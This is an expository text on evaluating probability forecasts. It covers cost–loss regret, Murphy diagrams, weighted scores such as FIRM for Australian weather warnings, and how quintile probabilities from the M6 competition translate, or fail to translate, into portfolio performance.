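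For a yes-or-no event, *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), expresses the result as a percentage of the savings that perfect forecasts would bring. If users are spread evenly across cost–loss ratios, a forecast's average value equals its Brier skill score, provided the analyst adds up all users' savings before dividing by the total savings from perfect forecasts. Averaging each user's own percentage gives a different number.

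The assumption that users' ratios are "spread evenly" comes with a second one, that every user has the same potential loss. If the ratios are still spread evenly but protection costs everyone 1, a user with ratio c stands to lose 1/c, so users with low ratios have far more at stake. The average regret is then P if the event doesn't happen and −log P − 1 + P if it does. This is also a proper score, but when the event happens it grows without limit as P approaches zero. For these users it is a better guide than the RPS.

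### A better score and a worse decision

Suppose the chance of a dry season is either 10% or 70%, and the chance of a wet one is either 5% or 25%. All four combinations are equally likely, and the remaining probability goes to a near-normal season. Forecaster A knows which chance of a dry season applies but not which chance of a wet one, so always gives "wet" its average of 15%. Forecaster B knows which chance of a wet season applies but always gives "dry" its average of 40%. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated.

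| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected squared error, dry threshold | 0.1500 | 0.2400 |
| Expected squared error, wet threshold | 0.1275 | 0.1175 |
| Expected RPS | 0.2775 | 0.3575 |
| Average expense of a user who can protect against a wet season for 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.075 |

A has a much better RPS than B. But with A, the user in the last row sees a 15% chance of a wet season every time, protects every time, and pays 0.10. With B, the same user protects when the chance is 25% and doesn't when it is 5%. Half the seasons cost 0.10 and the other half cost 0.05 on average, so the overall average is 0.075.

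The skill scores are an even worse guide to what the forecasts are worth to this user. Always forecasting the long-run frequencies of 40%, 45% and 15% gives an expected RPS of 0.3675, so A has a skill score of 0.245 and B only 0.027. Yet A's forecasts save the user nothing, because the user would have protected every season anyway, while B's reduce the user's costs by a quarter.

B is the better guide for everyone who can protect against a wet season at a ratio between 0.05 and 0.25, not just at 0.10, and outside that range the two are equally good for wet-season decisions. A is the better guide for everyone who can protect against a dry season at a ratio between 0.1 and 0.7. A's advantage covers more ratios and is larger at its peak, so it contributes 0.09 to the difference in RPS, while B's contributes 0.01 in the other direction. The net difference is 0.08 in A's favour, but the users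 for whom B is better would still make worse decisions with A.

### Rankings that hold for every user

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs, if and only if adding noise to the first could produce the second.

A rival who receives B's information about wet seasons but misreads it one time in five would give calibrated probabilities of 9% and 21%, where B gives 5% and 25%. The user who can protect for 0.10 pays an average of 0.095 with the rival's forecasts and 0.075 with B's. A user whose protection costs 0.30 never buys it and pays an average of 0.15 with either. No user does better with the rival, because anyone with B's information could deliberately misread it one time in five and do as well as the rival's users.

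A and B can't be ordered this way, because neither can reproduce the other's forecasts. A forecaster who knew both chances could reproduce either set, so their forecasts would be at least as good as A's or B's to everyone who uses them. That forecaster's expected RPS would be 0.2675.

Ehm and colleagues use the word dominance for a related idea: one forecast dominates another if its expected score is at least as good under every proper score in a given class. They cite a theorem by Holzmann and Eulert (2014) that if two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other does and more, the better-informed one dominates. They also stress that in practice forecasters hardly ever make ideal use of their information, and that each usually knows something the other doesn't. Dominance therefore has to be checked in the data.

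A Murphy diagram, named after Allan Murphy, compares forecasters of a yes-or-no event by plotting each one's average regret against the cost–loss ratio c. If one forecaster's curve is never above the other's, that forecaster is at least as good for every user and on every proper score. If the curves cross, some users should prefer one forecaster and some the other, and we can construct two proper scores that rank the two differently.

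The table gives points from such a diagram for wet seasons. It adds a forecaster D, also calibrated, who says 10% in nine seasons out of ten and 60% in the tenth.

| Cost–loss ratio | Regret, always 15% | Regret, B (5% or 25%) | Regret, D (10% or 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0425 | 0.0425 | 0.0425 |
| 0.10 | 0.085 | 0.060 | 0.085 |
| 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 0.080 |
| 0.40 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.070 |
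| Expected Brier score (twice the area under the curve) | 0.1275 | 0.1175 | 0.1050 |

B and D both do at least as well as the constant forecast at every ratio, as any calibrated forecaster must. Their curves cross at a ratio of about 0.16. D has the better Brier score, but a user with a ratio of 0.10 gains nothing from D and a good deal from B.

Murphy and Martin Ehrendorfer found this pattern in 1987, when they studied how accuracy relates to value in the cost–loss setting. Forecasts with the same Brier score, their measure of accuracy, could have a range of values to the same user, so accuracy could rise while value fell.

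With three or more categories, the forecast with the better score can lead to the worse decision even on a single occasion. *On the Nature of the Nonexistence of Ordinal Relationships* demonstrates this for an orchard with three kinds of night and three possible actions against frosts and freezes. Suppose, in a simpler orchard, that ordinary frost does no harm, a freeze destroys the crop, and protection costs a tenth of the crop. One forecast gives 60% for no frost, 35% for frost and 5% for a freeze. Another gives 30%, 50% and 20%. If ordinary frost comes, the second forecast is better on the RPS, the Brier score and the log score. But a grower who followed it would have paid for unnecessary protection, because its chance of a freeze was above 10%. With only two categories this can't happen on a single occasion, since moving probability towards what happened never increases any cost–loss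 user's regret.

For ordered categories, an analyst can draw one Murphy diagram per threshold. A forecaster with the lower curve on every diagram is at least as good for any user whose decision depends on a single threshold, but may not be for other users. Suppose one football forecaster always gives a draw 40% and gives the home side either 20% or 40%. Another always gives the home side 30% and gives a draw either 35% or 45%. If both are calibrated and each issues its two forecasts equally often, the first has the lower curve at both thresholds and the better RPS, 0.40 against 0.4175. But someone offered a bet that costs 0.40 and pays 1 if the match is drawn can expect to profit only by using the second forecaster.

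The curves in real Murphy diagrams often cross. In *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2024) compared automated thunderstorm forecasts for the seas north of Australia in the summer of 2022–23 with the official forecasts, which meteorologists produce by editing the automated ones. For next-day forecasts, the official version was worse for users with ratios between 22% and 29%, and as good or better for everyone else. Its regret spiked sharply at 28%. Loveday and colleagues trace this to a habit of capping the forecast just below 30% to keep it consistent with a separate outlook. The cap helped users who act at 30% or above and harmed those who act just below 30%.

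Loveday and colleagues also simulated forecasters with known faults. One halved every true probability and had an average Brier score of 0.106. Another added random noise and averaged 0.108, which is slightly worse, but its forecasts were better for users with a ratio of about 20%.

A crossing can also arise by chance. The differences at each ratio need confidence intervals, calculated as for any other score, and a crossing well inside them is not evidence that users should choose differently. For instance, the official forecasters' improvement at a ratio of 9.5% was statistically significant, but the difference at 29.5% was not. Jordan (2016), in *Facets of Forecast Evaluation*, suggests using the diagram to check whether a claim of superiority fits the user's own preferences, which often requires looking at only a small part of it.

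### Weighting the decisions at stake

If equal weights don't describe the users, an evaluator can choose others. Regret at a single threshold and a single c is proper, like any score built from a user's payoff. A weighted sum of these regrets is also proper if the weights are non-negative and fixed in advance. It is strictly proper if every threshold has positive weight in every interval of c, however short.

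Gneiting and Raftery present a 1989 theorem by the statistician Mark Schervish that essentially every proper score for a yes-or-no event can be built this way, as a weighting of cost–loss ratios. The Brier score weights all ratios equally. The log score gives a ratio c the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at one half and about 51 at 2%. Choosing between the two scores therefore involves deciding which users should get more weight.

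One simple choice is to count only the users whose ratios lie between two limits. The evaluator raises any probability below the lower limit to that limit, lowers any probability above the upper limit to that limit, and calculates the squared errors as usual. The difference between two forecasters' squared errors is then exactly twice the difference in their regret, added up over that range. Forecasters should still report the probabilities they believe.

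The table applies this to forecasters A and B from the dry–wet example.

| Users who count | A's lead at the dry threshold | B's lead at the wet threshold | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ratios, equal weights (the RPS) | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | A ahead by 0.0800 |
| Ratios from 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.0113 | 0.0100 | A ahead by 0.0013 |
| The same ratios, wet threshold counted twice | 0.0113 | 0.0200 | B ahead by 0.0088 |

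A's large lead came mostly from users who would pay more than a quarter of the loss to protect against a dry season. Without them, the two forecasters are nearly tied, and giving wet seasons moderately more weight puts B ahead.

The weights can also be placed on just a few ratios. Australia's Bureau of Meteorology issues a thunderstorm outlook with three levels: "nil" for a chance below 9.5%, "possible" from 9.5% up to 29.5%, and "likely" above that. These levels are ranges of probability for one yes-or-no event, unlike the categories of the RPS. Loveday and colleagues score the outlook by adding the regrets of two users, one with a ratio of 9.5% and the other with a ratio of 29.5%. They double both regrets so that equal weights over all ratios would give the Brier score. This is a case of the Fixed Risk Multicategorical (FIRM) score, and it gives these penalties.

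| Outlook | No thunderstorm | Thunderstorm |
|---|---|---|
| Nil | 0 | 3.22 |
| Possible | 0.19 | 1.41 |
| Likely | 0.78 | 0 |

The penalty of 3.22, for example, is 2 × (0.905 + 0.705), because both users are unprotected when a storm follows a "nil" outlook. A forecaster who believes the chance of a storm is 20% expects a penalty of 0.64 for "nil", 0.43 for "possible" and 0.62 for "likely", so the expected penalty is lowest for "possible", the level that matches the forecaster's belief. "Nil" and "possible" have equal expected penalties when the chance is 9.5%, and "possible" and "likely" do when it is 29.5%.

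The score lets us compare a three-level outlook with forecasts in percentages. The bureau's specialist team beat the outlooks implied by the official forecast by 0.057, and those implied by the automated system by 0.054. Halving the 0.057 gives the two users' combined saving, 0.029 per day and place. The team scored 0.001 worse than a new version of the system that supplies the automated forecast's probabilities, with a 95% interval from 0.015 better to 0.017 worse. The bureau could therefore start from the new system's probabilities with no apparent loss to these two users, at least over those seas in summer.

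The same data show that the choice of weights can reverse a ranking. The official forecast did better than the automated one on the Brier score but worse, by about 0.003, on the FIRM score. If the upper cut-off were 35%, the official forecast would do better with any weights on the two cut-offs.

*A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) sets out the general version for warnings with ordered outcomes. The designer chooses the thresholds, a weight for each, and one cost–loss ratio for all of them. One example is a warning service for daily rainfall in New South Wales, with thresholds at 50 mm and 100 mm, weights of 1 and 4, and a ratio of 0.25. The penalties at the lower threshold are therefore 0.75 for a miss and 0.25 for a false alarm, and those at the upper threshold are 3 and 1. The best strategy is to issue the highest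 warning whose threshold has more than a 25% chance of being exceeded.

Over 78,713 forecasts, an automated system and the bureau's official forecasts scored almost the same. Their average penalties, calculated from the published counts, were 0.0071 and 0.0072, slightly less than the averages Taggart and colleagues report. But misses made up 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the official forecasts' penalty. A service that had chosen a lower cost–loss ratio, because its users cared even more about misses, might have found the official forecasts clearly better.

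The split also showed how to improve the warnings. The official forecasts gave too many, and would have scored 7% better by warning only when the stated chance was above 34%. The automated system gave too few, and would have scored 3% better by warning whenever the stated chance was above 16%.

Choosing the weights is the hard part. A company that knows its costs and losses can base the weights on them. For a public service, Taggart and colleagues suggest consulting the community about false alarms and misses. If nobody can estimate the damage, they suggest making each threshold's weight inversely proportional to how often it is exceeded. Equal weights work well when the categories are about equally common and the errors about equally serious. When the dangerous categories at the top of the scale are rare, a forecaster who predicts them poorly can still get a good average score under equal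 weights, because few occasions reveal the weakness.

They also advise against giving each threshold of a public warning service its own cost–loss ratio. Suppose the ratio is 0.5 for heavy rain and 0.1 for very heavy rain, and the forecast chances of exceeding the two thresholds are 30% and 20%. The user should then act against very heavy rain but not against heavy rain, and no single warning level can express that. The score would still be proper for probability forecasts, so this is a reason to issue two warnings rather than abandon the weights.

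The score can also be adjusted to reduce the penalty for near misses. If a service warns of more than 100 mm and 99 mm falls, the warning counts as a full false alarm under the basic score. Under the discounted version, the penalty is proportional to the distance from the threshold, up to a limit. With a limit of 10 mm, the warning would receive a tenth of the full penalty. This changes the best strategy, so the forecaster can no longer rely on the 25% rule alone.

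Weather services often count hits, misses and false alarms instead, and Taggart and colleagues show how this can distort warnings. The critical success index divides the hits by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. To maximise it, a forecaster should warn when the chance of an event exceeds the index divided by one plus the index. That threshold is 23% for an index of 0.3 and 37.5% for an index of 0.6, so it depends on the forecaster's past record and not on the people at risk. Annual targets can distort warnings even more. The bureau is required to issue warnings for at least 70% of fire weather events, with false alarms making up no more than 40% of warnings. Late in the year, an office that is comfortably above the first target but missing the second does best by warning only when a fire weather event is nearly certain.

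The reference for a weighted score can be any alternative a user has to the forecast. *Evaluation and statistical correction of area-based heat index forecasts* (2024), for example, applies the FIRM score to Australia's heatwave warnings and compares the district forecasts with never issuing a warning.

### Scoring the losses themselves

A user with records of costs and losses could skip the weights and add up what acting on each forecaster's forecasts would have cost them. *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* argues for tying evaluation more closely to decisions in this way, and observes that textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mention it. The advantage is that the answer is exact for that user. It can include partial protection, a limited budget, or costs at one threshold that depend on action at another. The cost–loss model covers none of these, nor does it cover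 a portfolio, where the assets' outcomes interact.

The disadvantage most often raised against judging forecasts by realised losses is noise, and how much noise there is depends on the case. In the previous section, a forecaster who knew whether the odds leaned wet or dry needed about 840 seasons to show a better RPS than a forecast of equal thirds. Suppose a user can protect against a wet season for 0.38 of the loss that protection would prevent. The informed forecaster changes this user's decision only in wet-leaning seasons, when the chance of a wet one is 40%, and the expected saving in those seasons is only 0.02 of that loss. But each of them brings either a gain of 0.62 or a loss of 0.38, so by the same calculation as before, it would take about 9,400 seasons to demonstrate the advantage from realised losses.

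Realised losses do rather better for the user in the dry–wet example, whose ratio is 0.10. It takes about 310 seasons to show that B leads to lower losses than A, compared with about 370 for the squared error at the wet threshold. Realised losses are a poor guide mainly when the forecasts rarely change what the user does, or change it only when the choice hardly matters. In those cases, the user also has little to gain from knowing which forecaster is better.

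The more serious objection to scoring forecasts by one user's losses is that it ignores other uses. A forecaster paid according to the losses of a user who acts when the chance reaches 30% has no reason to distinguish a 29% chance from a 2% chance. If the user's costs change next year, past results at the old threshold may not help in deciding which forecaster to keep.

Calculated losses also depend on assumptions about how people behave. The cost–loss model assumes that users understand how good the forecasts are. *What is the true value of forecasts?* instead models people who learn from experience whether to rely on a forecast, and finds that they gain less than the cost–loss model predicts. The shortfall is largest for users with intermediate cost–loss ratios and forecasts of intermediate skill. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes*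 models damage that builds up over successive events and users who lose trust after repeated false alarms. Its estimates of value depend heavily on the assumptions about compounding.

Averages can also hide the losses that matter most to a user. An insurer, for example, may care less about the average season than about a year in which many losses coincide. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) extends the cost–loss analysis from expected losses to their variance and to extreme totals. Two forecasters with the same average regret can differ in the variance and extreme totals of the losses their users face if one forecaster's misses tend to occur together.

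An organisation that makes one stable decision and has years of records should choose between forecasters by its realised losses, with a weighted score as a check. If a forecast has many users, or uses that nobody can yet name, the weighted score should come first. Users often know the decision but not the exact ratio, in which case a narrow band of ratios is a good compromise. If the user in the dry–wet example knows only that protection costs between 0.08 and 0.12, limiting the probabilities to that range still puts B ahead of A. Showing this takes the same 310 seasons, and the result no longer depends on a guessed cost.

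## Turning category probabilities into a portfolio

An investor choosing among 100 assets can't decide on each one separately, because the risk each position adds to the portfolio depends on the others. M6 entrants submitted a weight for each asset alongside its five probabilities. A positive weight was a long position, which gains when the price rises, and a negative weight was a short position, which gains when it falls. The absolute values of the weights could add up to at most 1. The rules didn't prescribe a method for converting the probabilities into weights.

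After the contest, the organisers built their own portfolios from the entrants' probabilities, largely following a procedure in Richard Grinold and Ronald Kahn's 1999 textbook *Active Portfolio Management*. Each step of the procedure needs something that the RPS doesn't measure.

### From five probabilities to a weight

The procedure first computes the asset's expected quintile by multiplying the five probabilities by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and adding the results. A value of 3 is neutral, and the AbbVie forecast gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.8.

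Expected quintile only roughly approximates expected return, because neither it nor the RPS depends on the size of returns within each quintile. Suppose an asset is equally likely to land in any quintile, and its average returns in those quintiles are −8%, −3%, 0%, 3% and 8%. Its expected return is zero. If the last figure is 20% instead, the expected return rises to 2.4%, but the expected quintile is still 3 and every forecast gets the same RPS as before. Quintiles are also relative, so an asset can finish in the top quintile and still lose money in a falling market.

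Multiplying by the numbers 1 to 5 also treats the steps in return between categories as equal. If returns follow a normal distribution, the quintile averages are −1.40, −0.53, 0, 0.53 and 1.40 standard deviations from the mean, so the outer steps are larger than the inner ones. A user who thinks this fits their assets better can multiply by these figures instead.

The user then standardises the expected quintiles by subtracting their average across the 100 assets and dividing by their standard deviation. If the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, AbbVie's standardised score is 1.6. Standardising removes information about how confident the entrant was, which the RPS does measure. An entrant whose expected quintiles all lie between 2.9 and 3.1 can have the same standardised scores as one whose expected quintiles run from 2 to 4.

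An assumed information coefficient (IC) takes the place of the entrant's stated confidence. The IC is the correlation across assets between predicted and realised relative returns. The formula for an asset's expected return, usually called its alpha, is

alpha = IC × volatility × standardised score,

where volatility is the standard deviation of the asset's return. This is the best straight-line prediction of a return from a score that has that correlation with it. With an IC of 0.05 and a four-week volatility of 6%, AbbVie's alpha is 0.05 × 6% × 1.6 = 0.48%. Makridakis and colleagues tried ICs of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which they call moderate, good and exceptional. In practice ICs tend to be close to zero, because investors compete to exploit the same information.

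The last step is to choose the weights that give the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the portfolio's expected return divided by its standard deviation. M6's information ratio is a version of it. The standard deviation is calculated from a covariance matrix, a table showing how much each asset's return varies and how each pair of assets moves together. If the assets moved independently, each asset's weight would be proportional to its alpha divided by its variance, or to its standardised score divided by its volatility.

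The assumed IC has less effect here than one might expect from the formula, because doubling it doubles every alpha and the same weights still give the highest ratio. It guards against overly risky portfolios, as Makridakis and colleagues describe, only when the investor weighs expected return against something on a fixed scale, such as trading costs or a penalty for risk. When they also required a minimum level of risk, changing the assumed IC made very little difference.

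The ratio as printed divides by the variance, not the standard deviation. Halving every weight would double the ratio, so a program that followed the formula literally would make the portfolio as small as its constraints allowed.

### Joint movement and trading costs

The expected RPS depends only on each asset's own probabilities, but a portfolio's risk also depends on how the assets' returns move together. Suppose an investor favours 50 of 100 assets and puts 1% of the capital into each, with 1% short positions in the other 50. The IC is 0.07 and every asset has a four-week volatility of 6%, so the portfolio's expected return is 0.07 × 6% = 0.42% every four weeks. If the gains on the 100 positions are independent, the portfolio's standard deviation is 0.6%. The ratio of expected return to standard deviation is then 0.7 over four weeks, or about 2.5 annualized.

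If the favoured assets are mostly technology shares, the positions tend to succeed or fail together. With a correlation of 0.1 between each pair of gains, the standard deviation rises to about 2.0% and the annual ratio falls to about 0.8. The expected RPS is the same in both cases.

Grinold and Kahn's fundamental law of active management gives the same results. Shimizu (2020) summarises this law in *Attribution of Ex-Post Realized Sharpe Ratio to the Predictability of the Ex-Ante*: the information ratio equals the IC times the square root of the breadth, which is the number of independent forecasts a year. With a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the 100 positions are equivalent to only about nine independent ones.

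Shimizu also gives an example in which the return forecasts are perfect but the portfolio is still not the best one. Three assets return 6%, 4% and 1%, with standard deviations of 8%, 8% and 2%. The first two have a correlation of 0.6. The best portfolio puts 25%, 3% and 72% in the three assets and has a Sharpe ratio of 0.90. An investor who knows the returns but believes that the standard deviations are 10%, 6% and 2%, and that the assets are uncorrelated, chooses weights of 14%, 26% and 59% and gets a ratio of 0.79. Correcting only the correlation would leave the ratio at 0.79, while correcting only the standard deviations would raise it to 0.86.

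The RPS also leaves out trading costs, as did M6's investment score. M6's return formula applies the same weights every day, as if investors could restore them each evening for free. In the example with 100 positions, suppose the favoured assets change at random every four weeks. About half the positions then switch between long and short, which requires trading an amount equal to the whole capital. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, the expected 0.42% falls to 0.32%. A signal with the same IC that rarely changes would cost almost nothing to follow.

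### Volatility against direction

A forecaster can beat M6's uniform forecast without any reason to prefer one asset to another. Suppose half the assets are volatile and half are calm. The volatile ones land in the five quintiles with probabilities 0.3, 0.15, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.3, and the calm ones with 0.1, 0.25, 0.3, 0.25 and 0.1. A forecaster who knows which are which has an expected RPS of 0.183 for the volatile assets and 0.127 for the calm ones. The average is 0.155 on M6's scale, where the uniform forecast scores 0.16.

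But every asset's expected quintile is 3. Standardising the scores would mean dividing by a standard deviation of zero, so the organisers' rule for such entries was to divide by 1.41 instead. The standardised scores and the alphas are all zero. Every portfolio then has the same expected return, so the optimiser can't use expected return to choose between them.

A second forecaster has some information about direction. For half the assets the probabilities are 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 and 0.22, and for the other half they are the same numbers in reverse order. The expected RPS is about 0.1595, barely better than the uniform forecast. But the expected quintiles are 3.1 and 2.9. Quintile numbers have a standard deviation of 1.41 across the 100 assets, so the IC is 0.1/1.41, or about 0.07.

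The table adds two more forecasters, one with a strong directional signal and one that has the same weak signal as before but exaggerates it fivefold.

| Forecast for half the assets | Forecast for the other half | Expected RPS | Expected quintiles, as forecast | IC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 0.1600 | 3 and 3 | None |
| Volatile: 0.30, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30 | Calm: 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.1550 | 3 and 3 | None |
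| Weak direction: 0.18, 0.19, 0.20, 0.21, 0.22 | Mirror image | 0.1595 | 3.10 and 2.90 | 0.07 |
| Strong direction: 0.12, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.28 | Mirror image | 0.1549 | 3.32 and 2.68 | 0.23 |
| Exaggerated: 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | Mirror image | 0.1678 | 3.50 and 2.50 | 0.07 |

The volatility forecaster and the strong directional forecaster have almost the same RPS, but only the directional forecasts are useful to the procedure. The exaggerating forecaster scores worse than the uniform forecast, but standardising removes the exaggeration, so the procedure builds exactly the same portfolio as it would from the unexaggerated forecast.

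The expected quintile equals 5 minus the sum of the first four cumulative probabilities. For a volatile asset these are 0.3, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.7, compared with 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for the uniform forecast. The differences are +0.10, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.10, which sum to zero, so the expected quintile is the same under both forecasts. The RPS squares the differences before adding them, so all four improve the expected score if the forecast is right.

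To find out how much of a forecaster's advantage comes from spread and how much from direction, one can average each asset's five probabilities with the same five in reverse order and score the result. The averaged forecast keeps the asset's spread but has no direction. If the original forecasts are calibrated, the averaged forecast's expected improvement on the uniform forecast is due to spread, and the rest of the original forecast's expected improvement is due to direction.

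For a calibrated forecaster, the RPS does limit the IC, which can't exceed √(10 × improvement in RPS) on M6's scale. An RPS of 0.155 is therefore compatible with any IC from zero to about 0.22. Because of the square root, a small improvement in RPS can matter a good deal if it is directional. Doubling the tilt in the weak signal doubles the IC to 0.14 but quadruples the improvement in RPS, from 0.0005 to 0.0021.

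An investor who cares about direction should calculate the IC as well as the RPS, partly because the IC needs less data to detect a weak signal. M6 produced 1,200 outcomes, 100 in each of twelve periods. If they were independent, the weak signal's expected IC would be 2.4 standard errors above zero, while its expected RPS advantage would be only 1.2. Both figures are lower when assets move together.

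### What volatility knowledge is good for

Knowing which assets are volatile helps an investor decide how much to buy, but not what to buy. If returns are normally distributed, a 0.3 chance of finishing in the top fifth for volatile assets and a 0.1 chance for calm ones imply that the volatile assets have about 2.4 times the standard deviation, as with four-week volatilities of 8.5% and 3.5%.

Suppose the investor also has a directional signal with an IC of 0.07 for both kinds of asset, and that the gains are independent. Equal positions in all 100 assets give an annual ratio of about 2.3. The ratio rises to 2.5 if each position is inversely proportional to the asset's volatility, which gives calm assets about 2.4 times as much money as the others. Without the directional signal, the expected gain would be zero however the positions were sized.

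Quintile forecasts aren't the best source of information about portfolio risk. If every asset became twice as volatile, the ranking probabilities wouldn't change, but the same portfolio would be twice as risky. The M6 organisers estimated volatility from ten years of daily prices. They note that a single asset's volatility is fairly easy to forecast because it persists, while the relations between assets are harder to estimate. In *Volatility forecasting for low-volatility investing*, Conrad, Kleen and Lönn (2026) use volatility forecasts directly to select stocks and set their weights, whereas low-volatility strategies often rely on past standard deviations.

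Volatility also affects probabilities that look purely directional. He, Lyu and Zhou (2024), in *Empirical Asset Pricing with Probability Forecasts*, show that if returns are normal, the probability that a stock beats the market depends on its expected lead divided by the standard deviation of that lead. A stock with an expected lead of 1% and a standard deviation of 5% has a 58% chance of beating the market. One with an expected lead of 1.5% and a standard deviation of 10% has a 56% chance. Ranking by probability puts the first stock ahead, although the second has the higher expected return. The M6 procedure allows for this by multiplying each score by the asset's volatility.

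He and colleagues sorted US stocks into ten groups by their forecast probability of beating the market, and adjusted the groups to have similar volatility. Buying the top group and shorting the bottom one gave annual Sharpe ratios between 1.27 and 1.51 in tests covering 1987 to 2020. Combining the probabilities with ordinary return forecasts raised the ratios to between 1.64 and 1.74. Probability forecasts can support a profitable portfolio on paper if they carry information about the direction of returns and the investor deals with volatility separately.

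### When a score is an investment result

The link between log scores and the growth of a bettor's wealth comes from the physicist John Kelly, who in 1956 analysed a bettor maximising long-run growth.

Suppose a market sells a ticket for each category that pays 1 if the category occurs. The ticket for category k costs pₖ, and the prices add up to 1, so they can serve as the market's probabilities. The bettor believes the probabilities are qₖ and divides all their wealth among the tickets, with a share bₖ on category k. If that category occurs, their wealth is multiplied by bₖ/pₖ. The expected growth, measured by the logarithm of wealth, is

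Σ qₖ log(bₖ/pₖ).

Because the prices are fixed, the bettor has to maximise Σ qₖ log bₖ. A forecaster who wants the best expected log score faces the same problem, and the solution is bₖ = qₖ, so the bettor's stakes equal their probabilities. When category k occurs, the growth is log qₖ − log pₖ, which is the market's log score minus the bettor's. This equality holds for every bet, whether or not the bettor's beliefs are right.

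This bettor would value the forecasters in the table differently than a fund manager would. If all five tickets cost 0.20, knowing which assets are volatile produces expected growth of about 9.1% per bet, compared with 3.3% for the strong directional signal and 0.25% for the weak one. The volatility forecast does best because the bettor can buy tickets on both outer quintiles, while someone who can only buy or short the asset can't. A pair of options would come closer, since it can pay off after a large move in either direction. Exaggeration also hurts the bettor, whose wealth shrinks by about 4.3% per bet in logarithmic terms after staking the exaggerated probabilities when the weak signal is true.

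For the result to hold, the bettor must care only about long-run growth, have tickets available for every category, and be able to stake any amount without moving the price. They must also make one bet at a time, because they can't stake their whole wealth on each of 100 assets at once. And the market must not charge a margin. If every ticket costs 0.21 instead of 0.20, the best available growth from the weak signal falls from 0.25% to about 0.03%, although the difference in log score between the bettor's forecast and the uniform one doesn't change.

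The log score matches the Kelly bettor, and other attitudes to risk lead to other scores. In *Scoring Rules, Generalized Entropy, and Utility Maximization*, Jose, Nau and Winkler (2008) score a forecast by the utility a risk-averse investor ends up with after using it to trade against a market of this kind. With a standard group of utility functions and the market's prices as the baseline, a single-period problem produces the pseudospherical family and a two-period problem produces the power family, both introduced earlier.

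A more cautious investor might have a utility of minus one divided by wealth. With the volatile asset's probabilities and tickets priced at 0.20, the Kelly bettor ends up with 1.5 times their starting wealth if the asset lands in an outer fifth and 0.5 times if it lands in the middle one. The cautious investor spreads the stakes more evenly and ends up with 1.25 times and 0.72 times in the same two cases. The score that matches this utility therefore penalizes a low probability for the actual outcome differently from the log score.

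The RPS is in neither family. It matches the many separate cost–loss decisions at the thresholds described in the previous section, rather than a single investor who puts all their wealth into one set of tickets.

### Error measures and Sharpe ratios

The same gap between accuracy and investment results appears when investors forecast returns as plain numbers. Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, cite studies going back to 1991 that found only a fragile link between accuracy and results. They studied this link using forecasts with a known amount of foresight, which they made by mixing an average of past returns with 0% to 10% of the return that actually followed.

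With more foresight, these forecasts produced a higher Sharpe ratio when used to decide when to hold US shares. When they were used to build optimised portfolios from US industry groups, the Sharpe ratio rose at first and then declined or fluctuated as foresight increased. Average returns went up, but the forecasts became more spread out, which led the optimiser to take extreme positions. Part of the decline may come from the Sharpe ratio itself, which counts an unusually large gain as risk. A fund that alternates between gains of 1% and 9% has a lower ratio than one that alternates between 1% and 3%.

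The opposite can happen too. Salcher and colleagues report a finding by the economist Bryan Kelly and co-authors that a forecast can be valuable for timing the market without having a lower squared error than the historical average. For example, if an investor's return forecasts are right in direction but five times too large, their squared error is worse than that of forecasting zero for everything, yet the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio is the same as with forecasts of the right size.

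Squared error also gives errors in every asset the same weight, but some errors change an optimiser's positions much more than others. If assets are independent, an error of 1% in the expected return of an asset with 3.5% volatility changes its position about six times as much as the same error for one with 8.5% volatility. The difference can be larger still when assets are correlated. If two assets have equal volatility and a correlation of 0.9, overestimating both returns by 0.5% gives the same average squared error as overestimating one and underestimating the other by 0.5%. But the second pair of errors moves the positions 19 times as far, because buying one asset and shorting the other appears to offer a return for little risk.

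In a later article, *Lost in Translation? Risk-Adjusting RMSE for Economic Forecast Performance* (*Journal of Forecasting*, 2026, issue 5, as listed by EconPapers), Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke derive an error measure that accounts for risk across several assets at once. The usual root mean squared error (RMSE) is a special case under quite restrictive assumptions. Using simulated and real returns, they examine how much each assumption weakens the measure's ability to explain why a portfolio fell short of the best attainable Sharpe ratio. The measure applies to return forecasts, so someone with quintile probabilities would first have to convert them into expected returns.

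A more direct approach is to run each forecast through the investor's own decision rule and compare the results after costs. Wright (2026), in *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions*, proposes this for forecasts that give a full probability distribution. The rule gives the best position after spreads, fees and the trade's effect on the price, within limits on borrowing, turnover and concentration. The forecast's score is the loss from that position. Overconfident forecasts score badly because they lead to large positions and frequent trading.

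Wright also recalibrates the forecasts, giving most weight to errors that would change the decision most. The weights vary over time because an error matters most when trading is expensive or a limit, such as a cap on turnover, is binding. Even a small distortion in the forecast can then change which limits bind and how the investor uses the trading they allow. A score that gives fixed extra weight to large losses can't account for these changes in costs and limits, because its weights depend only on the outcome.

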